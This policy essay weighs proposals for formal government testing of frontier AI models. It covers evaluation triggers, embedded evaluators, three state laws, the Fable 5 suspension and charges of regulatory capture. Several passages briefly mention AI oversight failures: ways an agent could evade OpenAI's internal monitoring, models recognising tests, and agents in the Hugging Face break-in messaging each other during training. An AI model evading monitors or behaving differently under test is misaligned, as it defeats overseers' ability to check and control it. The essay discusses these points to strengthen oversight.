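Some of these additions are harder to design than they look. A duty to submit models for review needs a trigger that officials can observe without access to the model. A capability score wouldn't work, because someone would have to test the model to know whether the duty applied. New York's new AI law uses annual revenue, which is easy to check but would not cover a well-funded laboratory that has not sold anything yet.

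A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the evaluator misses it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. Commenting on the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time. The requirement would therefore have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish on time. But if a missed deadline blocked the release, an understaffed agency could keep a model off the market by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to let the developer proceed unless the agency gives written reasons for one fixed-length extension.

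Developers change their models often, so repeating the full evaluation after every update would overwhelm the evaluator. The evaluator could instead run a short automated set of secret tasks on each new version, and repeat the full evaluation if the score rose by an agreed amount or the developer weakened a safeguard.

The record of errors would take longest to build, because there are so few frontier models. To speed this up, someone outside the testing team could plant hidden faults in some models, mix these with harmless models, and count the team's misses and false alarms. If the team caught all 20 planted faults, its true miss rate for such faults could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Still, this estimate would be much better than what anyone has now, and the agency could publish it without revealing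 any test questions.

### What the main proposals cover

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists made the most modest proposal. The Defense Department would choose third-party assessors from its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres are private or university organisations that work under long-term government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

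This would put a second group of experts between the developer and the NSA and would make it harder to choose partners based on connections. But federal agencies would keep the final decision, and the centres already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be more independent of Anthropic than of the Pentagon. A developer could also still decline to take part, because the plan keeps the order's basic design.

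Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The legislative outline in his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) adds mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would cover a company's use of its own unreleased models, which a review tied to release does not reach. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

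*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published in November without a named author, is modelled on nuclear safety and biosafety. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to jointly write and publish a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check it against real incidents. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies with full access to models and facilities. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability, though the section on liability is mainly about AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions.

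This framework separates the people who write the scale from those who apply it, and it starts during development. However, it sets no deadline for an examiner's decision and allows no appeal, so a developer could not contest a mistake by even a thorough examiner.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Under the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the developer's own staff could use them widely. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months,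 by which time today's frontier models may be ordinary.

The proposals disagree most about who should do the testing. Private assessors can hire quickly and pay well, but may depend on the companies they test for business. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be both faster and more independent than building a private industry. That seems right for classified tests, which need government staff anyway, but experienced outside groups already exist for testing a model's conduct.

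### Evaluators inside the companies, and three state laws

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements with state laws, using the descriptions of those laws in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

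| Arrangement | Access for outsiders | Publication and reporting | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access like employees' | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions; its other evaluators get less access |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever each agreement covers | Assessors publish independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
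| California, since January 2026 | No required audit | Public safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Mainly documents and incidents |
| New York, from January 2027 | No required audit | Public safety framework; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue; first fine at most $1 million |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Otherwise similar to the other two | Audits may come after a model is obsolete |

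Deep access has already exposed a problem that a pre-release test could not have found. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. When the work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

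Publication rights have not guaranteed that evaluators can publish their evidence. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Even short redactions can therefore remove what a reader would need to check the conclusion. METR still published its conclusion, and separately criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. No government tester has published anything comparable about an unreleased American model since the classified review began.

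These agreements also last only as long as the companies want them. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That may make outside audits more common, but developers can replace auditors they find too strict.

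The state laws are harder to withdraw from, but their main duties concern documents and incidents, and the penalties are small. For a company just above New York's revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect how California implements its law to matter well beyond the state. California may also go further. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in November on state proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories.

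People disagree about whether Congress should let such laws stand. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the states' rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would have replaced them. The three bills now in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. A single national rule would be simpler, but until one is in force, the state laws are the only statutes that require frontier developers to report incidents promptly.

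### The Fable 5 dispute under a formal procedure

Would the government still have suspended Fable 5 if a law in force in June 2026 had required a published standard for judging how serious a bypass is, written decisions, and an appeal panel whose members could read secret evidence?

A duty to submit models for testing would have changed nothing, because Anthropic had already let the government test the model's safeguards. More testing probably wouldn't have changed much either. Testers might have found Amazon's narrow bypass, but Anthropic had already warned that such bypasses were likely. Finding one would have mattered only if someone had to decide whether it was acceptable.

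The standard would have required officials to decide, before the launch on 9 June, when a bypass helped attackers enough that a model had to come off the market. They might then have approved Fable 5 on condition that Anthropic repaired narrow bypasses within a fixed time. A written approval would also have prevented the later confusion about whether the government had cleared the model or had just not objected.

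When Amazon called on Thursday evening, the evaluator would have had to get the technique, pass it to Anthropic and try the same tasks on other models. If the evaluator had found over the weekend, as Anthropic later did, that other models could reproduce the exploit, Fable 5 would probably have stayed on the market.

Officials who still saw an emergency could have ordered a temporary suspension, but they would have had to give Anthropic their reasons. The company could then have taken its comparison to the panel, along with the opinion of an outside expert such as Katie Moussouris. If the law gave officials two days to explain and the panel five days to decide, a mistaken suspension would have lasted about a week, compared with 18 days for the actual one.

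This depends on what the standard required. Anthropic needed up to 18 days to train and deploy the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. A law that kept every model with a known bypass off the market until the developer fixed the bypass would have led to much the same suspension, though a better documented one.

Even with a formal evaluation, the government might have suspended Mythos 5 over the reported suspicion of Chinese access, since no test of a model can show who has been using it. A panel with security clearances could at least have checked whether the evidence existed, which nobody outside the government could do. But the Commerce Department could still have bypassed the procedure with an export-control letter, unless the law had made the procedure the only way to withdraw a model on these grounds.

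### Delay, leaks and scarce experts

Every added step takes time, as the Federation of American Scientists concedes about its own plan. If Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones, as one of Reuters' sources said, a 30-day review uses up a third of that lead in the market, but less of the lead in research, because the developer can keep building its next model. The delay reduces the developer's sales and keeps the model from customers, including defenders who could have used it to find software flaws. Evaluators who work inside a company from early on can do much of their testing before the model is finished, which shortens the wait at the end.

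More evaluators also mean more people who could leak a model or its secrets. Having examiners work on the developer's premises reduces this risk, since the parameters don't have to leave the building. Examiners who moved between companies would still learn trade secrets from each, so the law would need rules on rotation and later employment.

Finding evaluators may be harder. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. CAISI, the obvious home for examiners, has no permanent leader. The number needed is fairly small, though. At six evaluators per laboratory, the number of METR staff for Anthropic, five laboratories would need 30. Six may well be too few, but even three times as many would be only 90. Most of them could work without a security clearance, because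 only the classified tests and the intelligence about adversaries require one.

### Large firms and David Sacks's charge of capture

An evaluation costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company. If it cost $5 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, while one with $10 million would spend half. The original FRONTIER Act addressed this by setting lighter duties for smaller developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a small company can build a dangerous model, and an exemption by size would leave that model untested. The government could avoid this by testing small developers' most capable models at public expense.

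David Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic in June, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The charge deserves a serious answer because Anthropic already has METR inside the company and a large safety staff, so rules requiring either would cost it less than they would cost a newcomer. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and companies that agree on rules for their own industry are often protecting their position in it.

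But groups that don't compete with these companies want rules at least as strict. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government, not AI companies (ARI, 2026). Amodei's proposed wait before using a stronger model to help build the next one would also apply most often to the leading companies, including Anthropic.

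The same charge applies to the informal review, since a few large developers commented on its draft rules. Under a public law, Sacks could point to the clause that favours Anthropic and ask Congress to remove it. His charge is a good reason to keep developers from writing the thresholds, but a weak reason to prefer a review whose thresholds nobody else can read.

### A public summary beside the classified report

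A formal evaluation would still have to keep test questions, unrepaired flaws and intelligence about foreign hackers classified, and it might have to do the same with the exact threshold. The evaluator could put these in a classified report and publish a short summary after the model's release. The summary would give the dates of the review, the kinds of danger tested, the hours and computing budget, whether the safeguards were on, the decision and any conditions.

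For an imaginary model, the evaluator might report that testers spent 2,400 hours over 26 days on cyber, biological and conduct tests, found two narrow bypasses but no universal one, and approved release on condition that the developer repaired both within ten days. Publishing this after the repairs would let customers see how much testing lay behind the approval while telling attackers almost nothing.

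Readers would still have to trust that the summary matched the secret report. Someone with a clearance who did not work for the evaluator, such as an inspector general or a member of the appeal panel, could read both and sign a statement that the summary was fair. If that person disagreed, the public should at least learn of the disagreement. The Energy Department's nuclear specialists already did something harder when they turned secret knowledge into a list that Anthropic's staff could use.

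### What would still get through

A formal evaluation would have the same statistical limits as an informal one, and some models would still recognise a test. An American law would also do little about open-weight models from Chinese laboratories.

Some harm would happen before a formal review of a finished model began. The AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats controls on training and internal use as one gap in British law and safety evidence before release as another. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would help, but the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were already exchanging messages during training, before there was a finished version to approve.

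More testing would also create some danger. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* discusses, began in a hacking test, and Anthropic's and AISI's tests had similar accidents. A law requiring such tests of every frontier model would lead to many more of them, often run by organisations new to the work. The law should therefore also require testers to isolate the models properly and watch the tests as they run, and require someone other than the testers to check that they do.
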